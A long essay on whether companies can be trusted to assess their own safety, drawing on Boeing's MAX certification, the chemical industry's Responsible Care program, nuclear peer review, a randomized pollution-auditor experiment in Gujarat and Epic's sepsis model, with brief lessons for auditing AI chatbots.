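The FAA nearly returned this authority to Boeing too early. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell cites a finding by the Transportation Department's inspector general that FAA officials asked to return it in August 2023, claiming steady improvement, while the agency's own data showed quality declining. A door panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024, before senior officials could approve the request. Koenig (2024), in *Boeing safety ‘disconnect’ ripped in scathing report*, notes that bolts meant to hold the panel were missing after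 repairs at Boeing's factory.

That was a production failure, so it offers little evidence about the engineers who certify designs. But factory staff described similar pressure. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024) cites a Boeing survey of about 2,100 manufacturing employees, in which only 47% agreed that schedule pressure did not lower their team's standards. In some areas, Boeing let workers inspect their own work.

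From September 29, 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 planes in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). This allowed a direct comparison between company and government inspectors on planes from the same factories. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" from both, and it let Boeing issue all the certificates again from July 20. Funk (2026) describes the result in the same way in *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy*.

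The trial is some of the best evidence for self-testing, since Boeing's inspectors apparently did not miss what the FAA's would have found. The announcement gave no counts, though, and Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own, so they may behave differently when they no longer expect a comparison. The trial covered the final check, in which inspectors compare a finished plane with its approved design. That check could not have detected a fault like MCAS, which was part of the design.

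The FAA now delegates less of the work of certifying designs. When it certified the MAX-7, a smaller version of the plane, in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. The review took almost a decade. Some of that time went on technical problems, including a redesign of the engine's anti-ice system, so greater government involvement explains at most part of the delay. Even so, such scrutiny could cause long delays if regulators applied it to every product.

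### Pressure, missing information and too few regulators

Pressure on insiders explains some of what happened but not the most important technical mistakes. The Southwest contract gave Boeing a strong reason to avoid simulator training, and employees acted on it at the June 2013 meeting with a deputized engineer's consent. But engineers did ask about the single sensor and repeated activation, and the known replies read more like confident misjudgment than intimidation. The colleague who saw no safety problem in repeated activation may have sincerely believed that pilots would cope, and protecting engineers from retaliation would not have corrected that belief.

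The explanation that information was withheld has the most direct support. FAA officials let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual without knowing how powerful it had become, and the House committee concluded that the agency's technical staff would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details. Insiders had partly recognized the fault, but people with the authority to stop the plane never heard about it. Withheld information doesn't fully explain the failure either, because FAA officials learned about the redesign after the Lion Air crash, and the MAX kept flying for more than four months, until the second crash. The FAA grounded it only after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

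A staff shortage made the FAA more dependent on what Boeing chose to tell it. With more engineers, it might have kept the MCAS documents and asked harder questions about them. Its offices also communicated badly with one another, which more staff would not necessarily have fixed. The FAA evidently had its own problem with overridden findings too. Its managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists, as they did over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a draft 2020 survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification service believed outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, although only a quarter of the staff invited had answered, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

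The three causes reinforced one another. Boeing's commercial interest encouraged it to play down MCAS, its reporting lines kept the engineers' doubts inside the company, and the FAA was too stretched to discover them itself. Of the possible remedies, a direct line from the engineers to the FAA looks the most valuable, because it would have let them tell the FAA what they already knew. It would have helped only if they had thought the matter worth reporting.

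### What an outside tester would have needed

Even an organization with no ties to Boeing would probably not have found the problem with MCAS by flying the MAX before its release, because the system became dangerous only when a sensor failed. If that happened once in 100,000 flights (an invented figure), a tester who made 1,000 flights would have had about a 1% chance of seeing it. The retailer's outside tester could find the unsafe car seat by asking the chatbot 300 times, but nobody can test an airliner that way.

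The tester would have had to cause the failure deliberately, which required knowing that MCAS existed, relied on one sensor and could activate again after the pilot had corrected it. Boeing had removed MCAS from the pilots' manual, so the tester would have needed the design documents, including the changes of March 2016, because an assessment of the original version would have understated the danger.

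It would also have needed a simulator that reproduced MCAS accurately and could feed it a false reading. It should have used ordinary airline pilots who had not been told what to expect. Boeing's test pilots were among those who dismissed the concerns about faulty readings, and they knew far more about the plane than the people who would fly it. With the right documents, equipment and pilots, a few sessions might have been enough, since Boeing's own test had produced the crucial result in 2012, more than four years before certification.

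Finally, the tester would have needed a way to report the result to someone who would act on it. Boeing would almost certainly have demanded a non-disclosure agreement in return for the documents, as it later did from the expert panel. Unless that agreement made an exception for safety findings, the tester could have warned only Boeing, whose engineers had already heard similar warnings from their colleagues. A right to report directly to the FAA would have been more useful, provided that somebody there had the time to read the report and the backing to act on it.

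## The chemical industry: self-regulation with and without sanctions

Boeing's engineers worked under a regulator that could ground an airliner, but Responsible Care, the safety program American chemical companies adopted in 1989, had much weaker enforcement. Each company judged its own progress and reported it to a trade association, which in the program's first decade expelled nobody for falling short. The companies also had to report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers could compare members with other chemical companies over many years, using better evidence than most self-assessment programs provide.

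### How members assessed themselves

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the whole industry, because most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major crisis in the industry, and less once the industry had set up a body to regulate itself. Nash writes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only where the public and government think an industry is unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

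The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on subjects from pollution to emergency planning. The codes specified what companies had to have in place, but not the results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no minimum amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

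Every year each member assessed how far it had adopted the codes and sent the association its findings, signed by the chief executive. The association later began contacting companies that seemed slow and offering them help. It said it would expel persistent offenders, but one of its own board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was partly responsible, since it often limits how far competitors may punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

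### Whether members polluted less

Some scholars thought self-regulation might work without sanctions because chief executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, managers would absorb new values, and companies would teach each other better methods. Many economists expected companies to sign up and do little. King and Lenox tested these predictions with data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals.

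The study used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Responsible Care had 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants. The comparison group was the rest of the chemical industry.

A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each by the size of spill that companies must report to the government. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, which means that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit in a given year:

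relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − emissions predicted from size and line of business

They put these differences on a common scale and averaged them across each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight. A company with a positive score was dirtier than its peers. A company improved if its score fell from one year to the next.

Members started out dirtier than comparable companies. They were also larger, more concentrated in chemicals and better known. King and Lenox measured how well known a company was by asking business students whether they recognized its name or brands. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was 0.045 points a year, which is statistically significant but small compared with the variation in yearly improvement (a standard deviation of about 0.4).

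A second comparison covered total emissions before and after the program began. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about two among members. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction that Responsible Care did nothing to cause.

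King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left the program. Companies again appeared to improve more slowly as members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because so few companies joined or left. The data therefore give no sign that the program reduced members' emissions, but they are much weaker evidence that it made members worse.

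### Free riding and other explanations

King and Lenox blame free riding. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 chemical companies can each spend $1 million on safety, and each company that does so improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $30,000 to every company. If they all spend the money, each gains $3 million for its $1 million. But a company that spends nothing saves $1 million and loses only $30,000. Every company has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, none of them gains anything. A company large enough to receive 40% of the total benefit would gain $1.2 million from its own spending, so it would spend the money whatever the others did. This helps explain why the largest and best-known companies were the keenest to join.

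Dirty companies can free ride by joining to look like clean ones, and members can free ride by adopting the code on paper but skipping the expensive parts. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham 1994) had already identified such collective action problems in Responsible Care. The evidence for the first kind of free riding is mixed. Members were dirtier than average, but most of the 130 companies in the program in 1990 had presumably belonged to the association before the code existed, and King and Lenox found no surge of dirty companies joining later. The second kind fits the results better, though nobody observed how much effort companies made.

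The study also did not check the self-assessments. Some members may have exaggerated their progress, but a company could also have truthfully reported adopting every practice while polluting as much as before, because the code set no targets for cutting pollution. Meta's product teams could similarly answer every question on a risk form truthfully and still miss important risks if the form does not cover them.

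Members may have looked worse for reasons other than shirking. Companies report their own emissions to the inventory, and members may have done so more carefully than others, which would make them look dirtier. Members may also have found pollution harder to cut. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, argue that if companies joined because they had this difficulty and wanted help, a simple comparison would make the program look worse than it was. They also criticize the production figures that King and Lenox used to estimate plant size in earlier years, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter the ratio of its output to the previous year's as 0.8, 8 or 80.

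They solved this by looking for influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly change pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, political pressure over a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make the company more willing to join Responsible Care. Joining would enroll its Louisiana plant too, but the pressure would not otherwise affect pollution there. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), applied this method to 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year.

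The exact figure is uncertain. The working paper, which covered fewer plants, found no change in pollution per employee on average and increases of 7–9% in only some versions of the analysis. The method also fails if plants of the same company share cleaner technology, since what happened in New Jersey would then directly affect plants in Louisiana. But two teams using different methods found no reduction.

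### Fewer accidents, but not less pollution

The same researchers reached a much more favorable conclusion about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, again before the program required outside certification. It counted only accidents that killed someone or sent at least three people to hospital, and estimated that membership prevented about three per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%.

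That estimate looks too high. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report in slides on the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, that members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. A 69% reduction would mean that members would otherwise have had about 4.3, nearly four times the non-members' rate. Members were larger and probably ran more hazardous plants, but that is a big gap to explain. When the researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, they found a more believable reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or somewhat under a third.

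Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think that the program drew senior managers' attention to safety. Chief executives had to sign the annual reports, and those from leading companies pressured laggards at regional meetings. Paying more attention to safety requires fairly little money, and a company that avoids an explosion saves on insurance and legal claims. But cutting toxic emissions often requires new equipment, and a company might get nothing back because the law did not regulate some of the chemicals. On this account, self-assessment works where the company already stands to gain from finding the problem.

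The American Chemistry Council reports that, as of 2024, its members' employee safety record was almost three times better than the chemical industry's as a whole. This is encouraging, but the figures don't show how safe the same companies would have been without the program.

### Outside certification from 2005

King and Lenox's results had some influence on the industry. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced outside verification for security. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, King writes that the industry responded constructively "after some initial resistance", changing the program's leadership and designing a way to discipline companies that did not comply.

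From 2005, all members had to have independent auditors inspect their headquarters and plants, and had to renew their certification every three years. If self-assessment had failed only because nobody checked it, emissions should have fallen faster at members' plants than elsewhere. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. King believed that the reforms had helped, but the paper he cited was published in 2005, too early to measure the results of certification.

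An earlier draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), suggests that so little changed because the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and checking its progress, but did not require any particular level of emissions. PwC's assessments of Facebook had a similar weakness, since PwC used criteria that Facebook's managers had written. It may also matter who picks and pays the auditor, which researchers in Gujarat tested by experiment.

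By 2002, government rules also covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13% in 1988, so non-members had to do most of the same things. Certification may work better elsewhere. The draft cites two careful studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001, the international standard on which the industry modeled its audits, cut pollution more than other plants did.

### Companies that report their own violations

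Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can reduce penalties for companies that look for their own violations of environmental law and report them. The EPA backs this self-assessment with inspections and fines.

*Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that had not used it and had been caught breaking the law. The companies that used it were more often large, and they tended to disclose violations of reporting rules, such as missing paperwork, more than serious emissions. A regulator that relied on these disclosures would therefore learn more about paperwork violations than about pollution.

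It is less clear why companies confess. The same study found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, took the opposite view, that regulators must put considerable effort into enforcement before companies will take part. The first study's choice of comparison group may explain some of the disagreement. Regulators had caught every company in its non-disclosing group, so inspectors had probably visited those companies unusually often, which would hide any tendency of inspections to encourage disclosure.

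Disclosure predicted better behavior, but only at plants with clean records. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied plants subject to the Clean Air Act. Among those with clean records, plants that committed to policing themselves went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. Among plants with a history of violations, the study found no such improvement, and regulators did not significantly relax their scrutiny.

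Regulators were apparently good at telling which promises to believe, though they learned more from a company's record than from its promise. Toffel and Short describe disclosure as a signal, which is useful only if badly run companies can't easily send it. Almost any company can join a voluntary program with no requirements, so joining reveals very little. Admitting a violation is harder, but evidently not hard enough to deter companies that would fail to improve. In the chemical industry, plants that used the disclosure policy later had much the same emissions trends as plants that did not, and formal enforcement was the best predictor of reductions.

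Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined what made companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely when they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment. A company that signs up to escape a threat gets what it wanted by signing, whereas one that expects inspectors next year still has a reason to do the work. Plants with poor compliance records were again less likely to follow through, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

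None of these researchers could randomly assign companies to disclose violations, join a program or face inspection. Managers who voluntarily report a violation may already have decided to clean up, and if so, the plant would have improved without the policy. Regulators also choose which companies to inspect, often picking those where they expect problems. Statistical controls can account only for differences that researchers can measure directly or through a good proxy.

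### Reactor operators who inspect each other

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants. They spend about two weeks at a plant, watch people work and give the plant an overall rating. Chief executives learn the ratings in front of one another, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs.

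| | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the company | Its own staff | A team that includes staff from other plants |
| What they judge | Adoption of management practices | How the plant runs |
| Who usually sees the result | The trade association | The company and its peers |
| What can happen to a laggard | Embarrassment and offers of help | Higher insurance costs, or a visit from the regulator |

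A visiting shift supervisor from another plant knows how a control room should work and will notice if the operators have got used to ignoring an alarm. A government inspector may not have that experience. The visitor also works for a different company, so the plant's managers cannot block a promotion or find a more agreeable colleague to sign the report, as one of Boeing's deputized engineers described. The visitor is only partly independent, because inspectors who expect their own plant to be inspected in return may be tempted to be lenient.

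Reactor operators had unusually strong reasons to resist that temptation. A serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them, including the best run. Chemical companies faced a similar threat after Bhopal, but there were far more of them and they competed for customers. Nuclear companies competed less because the government regulated electricity, so a company lost little by helping another improve.

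The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also backed INPO. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and that the commission then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company but do not belong to its industry association.

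Across all these programs, self-assessment seems to do better when someone outside can both check it and punish failure. Certification without much prospect of punishment did little for Responsible Care. The evidence is weaker for the nuclear industry than for the chemical industry. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when nearly every company in an industry joins a program at once, researchers have no non-members to compare them with. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO.

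Peer review would be harder to arrange for AI features. An engineer who builds chatbots for another retailer would know where to look for the unsafe car seat, but the first retailer would have to show a competitor an unreleased product. Former employees of such companies or specialists from another industry would be safer reviewers, though they would know less about the current technology. Retailers would also have less reason to be strict with each other, unless customers blamed all shopping chatbots for one chatbot's mistake.

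## Gujarat: an experiment on who picks and pays the auditor

Outside reviewers lose much of their independence when the company they review can choose, pay and replace them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured how much this matters in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They randomly selected about half of 473 factories, changed the terms on which pollution auditors worked there, and then checked both what the auditors reported and what the factories emitted. Random selection made the effects easier to isolate than in Responsible Care, where chemical companies had decided for themselves whether to join.

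### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995 farmers took the state government to court for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste into an irrigation canal. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by the nonprofit that supported the experiment, explains that the Gujarat High Court responded by ordering outside audits of polluting plants. The state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, had about 20,000 plants to monitor and too few staff to inspect them all.

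Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the plant and the board. As safeguards, the court barred audit firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row, required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, and allowed the board to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

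The low prices of audits suggest that these safeguards achieved little. Most plants in the study were textile factories, where a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and both plants and auditors said that a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000. Many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements at those prices. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board did not follow up on them.

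### New terms for half the plants

The 473 plants were in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues put 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one as a control group.

Under the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. Auditors were paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then did backchecks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, visiting unannounced, typically about ten days later, to measure the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew the percentage but not which plants would be checked. If each plant independently had a 20% chance of a backcheck, an auditor who falsified the results for ten plants would have had an 89% chance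 (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of a backcheck on at least one.

In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

error = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) / standard deviation of backcheck readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so dividing by it puts all the pollutants on one scale. The researchers averaged the errors and ranked the auditors by accuracy. The top half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

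Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made backchecks at some control plants, to find out how honestly auditors reported under the old system. Nobody had told the auditors that this might happen, and the results did not go to the board or affect anyone's pay. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the plants.

### Readings just below the limit

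The legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in chimney smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of the control plants met the limit, and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of it. In the backchecks, only 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

Suppose the limit is 150 milligrams, a plant emits 300, and its auditor wants it to pass. Reporting 20 might make an inspector curious, but 140 would seem normal for a plant that just meets the standard. If many auditors reason this way, their readings will cluster just under 150.

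The backchecks did not find the same cluster of readings just below the limit. They would have if the cluster had an innocent cause, such as plants cleaning their smoke only as much as the law requires, or the government setting the limit at a level that most plants could just meet. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Some auditors apparently wrote down a narrow pass even for plants that would have passed easily, because inventing a reading cost less than taking one.

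The same pattern appeared across eight air and water pollutants. The all-pollutant figures below are calculated from the study's estimates:

| Share of readings | Old system: auditors | Old system: backchecks | New system: auditors | New system: backchecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pollutants, within the legal limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| All pollutants, at 75–100% of the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
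| Particulates, at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

The study's best-known result, that 29% of audits under the old system falsely showed compliance, comes from the gap between 85% and 56%. The 29% counts readings of single pollutants, not plants. Under the new system the gap shrank by roughly 80%, to about five percentage points. Some auditors were evidently still inventing figures, since they put 39% of particulate readings in the suspicious band when only 14% belonged there.

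### The same auditors under both systems

The new system might have attracted more honest or more skilful auditors, which would make its rules look better than they were. The researchers could test this because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second.

The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when auditing a plant under the new system than under the old one. This suggests that the difference between the two groups did not come from the firms' skill or character, which would have affected their reports in much the same way at both. The comparison also counts against the idea that the higher fee simply let firms afford better work, since the extra money would have helped all their audits. The firms could measure pollution properly, and did so more often when they did not risk losing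 a client by reporting honestly.

The comparison has two weaknesses. It tracks audit firms rather than individual auditors, so a firm could have sent its more careful team to the plants where it expected backchecks, although that would still be a response to incentives. Also, the researchers could measure the size of auditors' errors against backchecks only for a smaller sample, and the difference within firms in that sample was not statistically significant.

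The result suggests that a company that suspects its safety auditors of leniency may achieve little by replacing them if the new auditors work on the same terms. An auditor's good record with one client is also weak evidence of honesty with another.

### The effect on pollution

Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at control plants. The scale of this difference can be illustrated with one of the water pollution measures, biochemical oxygen demand. This is the amount of oxygen that microbes use up in a water sample, and it indicates how badly waste would deprive a river's plants and fish of oxygen. At plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, it averaged 191 milligrams per litre, with a standard deviation of 203, against a legal limit of 30. A reduction of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than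 the limit itself but would leave the average plant at nearly five times the limit. This may help explain why the share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, a change that could be due to chance.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reduction, and the board's penalties probably explain why. When its own inspectors found a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in less than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. An honest audit therefore seriously threatened only the worst polluters. Self-policing in the American chemical industry also worked better when companies expected a regulator to act.

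The size of the average effect depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were genuine because those plants had histories of violations. J-PAL, the economists' research network, says in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that plants cut air and water pollutants by 28%, but the paper itself shows no clear reduction in air pollution. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

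### Which of the changes mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together because 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. They argue that each change depended on the others. Auditors could have pocketed a higher fee if nobody checked their work. Backchecks would have been a weak deterrent while plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would have kept winning business. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the laboratory tests would still have had a reason to skip them.

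Some separate evidence suggests that the bonus had an effect. The pollution that auditors reported at treated plants fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the bonus began. Nothing similar happened at the control plants. The bonus is the obvious explanation, though something else could have changed at the treated plants then.

A later reform in Italy comes closer to testing random assignment alone. Until 2012, Italian mayors could in effect choose the auditors who checked their towns' budgets. A computer then began to draw the auditors at random, while their tasks and the national rules on their fees stayed the same. Each town switched when its auditor's term ended, which for historical reasons happened at different times. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, used this timing to compare towns that had already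 switched with towns that had not, in a sample of 5,603 towns.

Debt repayments rose by 9% and budget surpluses by 8%. Towns did this mostly by collecting more property tax, not by cutting spending. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%, and the share with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to 1%. The effects were concentrated in towns whose auditor lived at least an hour away. The new auditors knew less about the towns, so independence seems to have mattered more here than local knowledge.

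Unlike in Gujarat, part of the improvement came from new auditors. In small towns, auditors who had never audited a municipality before accounted for most of it. But larger towns could receive only experienced municipal auditors, and their finances improved too, so the change in incentives or the loss of personal ties must also have mattered. Vannutelli had no backchecks, so the study measures how well towns met the national government's financial goals, not whether the auditors told the truth. In December 2019, large municipalities won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

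### Bias that auditors do not notice

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, often have the same conflict of interest, because the company that issues a bond pays for its rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of the problem. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these obligations more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them. The surveillance team was in much the same position as a central internal team at a software company.

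Neither study, as Duflo and colleagues summarize it, shows whether the raters knew they were being generous. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, a 1997 article by Bazerman and his co-authors in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that auditors usually do not know. Bazerman and his co-authors think bias mostly enters while the auditor is still weighing the evidence, whereas professional codes assume that an auditor sees the truth and then decides whether to report it. If the article is right, a tester who depends on a client is less likely to recognize a harm, as well as less likely to report it.

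Their main evidence comes from experiments in which people played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a road accident. All read the same documents and then predicted what a judge would award. Plaintiffs predicted substantially more than defendants did. Paying people for accurate predictions had no measurable effect. People who were told about the bias expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. The bias shrank considerably when people learned their side only after reading the documents.

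A close relationship with a client makes this worse. The auditor knows the people a bad report would hurt, while those a lenient one would hurt are mostly strangers. Losing the client would hurt the auditor immediately, but a scandal may never come. The client's practices may also deteriorate so gradually that the auditor gets used to each small lapse, and vague standards make the lapses easy to excuse.

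In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five doubtful sets of accounts. They asked half to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an investor thinking of buying into it. The company's auditors approved 29% of the accounts, compared with 21% for the investor's. Both groups had good reason to be careful, because all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the fraud at its client Enron, and had signed a consent form entitled "Auditor independence and bias".

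The difference is real but modest, and both groups rejected most of the accounts, so "impossibility" seems too strong. But the client was imaginary and nobody stood to lose a fee. In a further experiment by Moore and colleagues, members of the public who had acted as a buyer's or seller's agent still gave biased valuations in private, even though they could earn more by being accurate.

The misreporting in Gujarat looks much more deliberate. An auditor doesn't unconsciously change 300 milligrams to 140, and some auditors had probably measured nothing. A backcheck or a bonus can deter deliberate lies, but it may do little about an auditor who sincerely believes a lenient judgment. If the client no longer chooses or pays the auditor, both problems should shrink, because the auditor has less reason to please the client. The lawsuit experiments also suggest a simple precaution for AI testing,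 having people grade a chatbot's answers before they learn which company built it.

### The reform in Gujarat and the rest of India

Gujarat changed its audit rules in January 2015. 3ie announced that the state would assign auditors at random and double-check their work. The board introduced random assignment, using software that leaves neither officials nor auditors any choice, and fixed the fees. But as of 2019 the on-site backchecks had not begun. Officials were instead reviewing the reports at their desks, where they had little chance of spotting an invented reading of 140. The experiment never tested random assignment without backchecks, so it does not show how well Gujarat's actual system works. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar audits but changed nothing.

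In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors. The rules call for auditors to be assigned at random, but the auditors' tasks also include audits assigned by a project's owner. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and treat unauthorized disclosure of confidential information about a project as misconduct, which would make it hard for an auditor to publicize a finding that officials ignored. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that nearly half the posts at state pollution boards were vacant. A former head of one board said the authorities would still have to act on whatever the auditors found.

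In March 2026, the ministry chose the National Productivity Council to run the scheme. According to the council's web page *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*, application forms for auditors will be available soon.

### Backchecks for AI audits

AI companies that hire their own auditors, as the White House accord provides, could adopt random assignment and a central fund fairly easily. But the pool of AI evaluators is small, whereas almost 14,000 new auditors joined the Italian list. Auditors also need time to learn a complicated system, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year in such cases.

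Backchecks are harder to copy because they need something that a second person can measure. For the retailer's chatbot, that could be how it answers questions about the unsafe car seat. A second tester could repeat a random fifth of the auditor's questions, provided the retailer had kept the version that the auditor tested. One different answer would prove little, but a consistent difference over hundreds of questions would be hard to dismiss.

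Emotional dependence can't be measured in milligrams as pollution can, so two experts can disagree about whether a long conversation is harmful without either having lied or been careless. A backcheck could still use the chatbot's logs to confirm that the auditor held the conversations described in the report. An equally simple check in Gujarat would have caught any auditor who wrote down readings without taking them.

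## Epic's sepsis model: the developer's figures and the hospitals'

The backchecks in Gujarat assumed that two honest people measuring the smoke from one chimney should get similar readings. But two measurements of an AI model that warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis differed widely, even though nobody invented a number. Epic Systems, the American health-records company that built the model, made one measurement, and researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital used it, made the other.

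Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one in three patients who die in an American hospital has sepsis, and that doctors often can't be sure a patient has it while it is developing. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so even a few hours' warning could be valuable.

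Epic released the model in 2018. It was a statistical formula that turned the data in a patient's electronic record into a risk score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 minutes. Each hospital chose the threshold score at which staff got an alert. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, Epic developed the formula from records of more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, which ran hundreds of hospitals. Epic told them that the model's area under the curve was between 0.76 and 0.83.

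### What the accuracy figures mean

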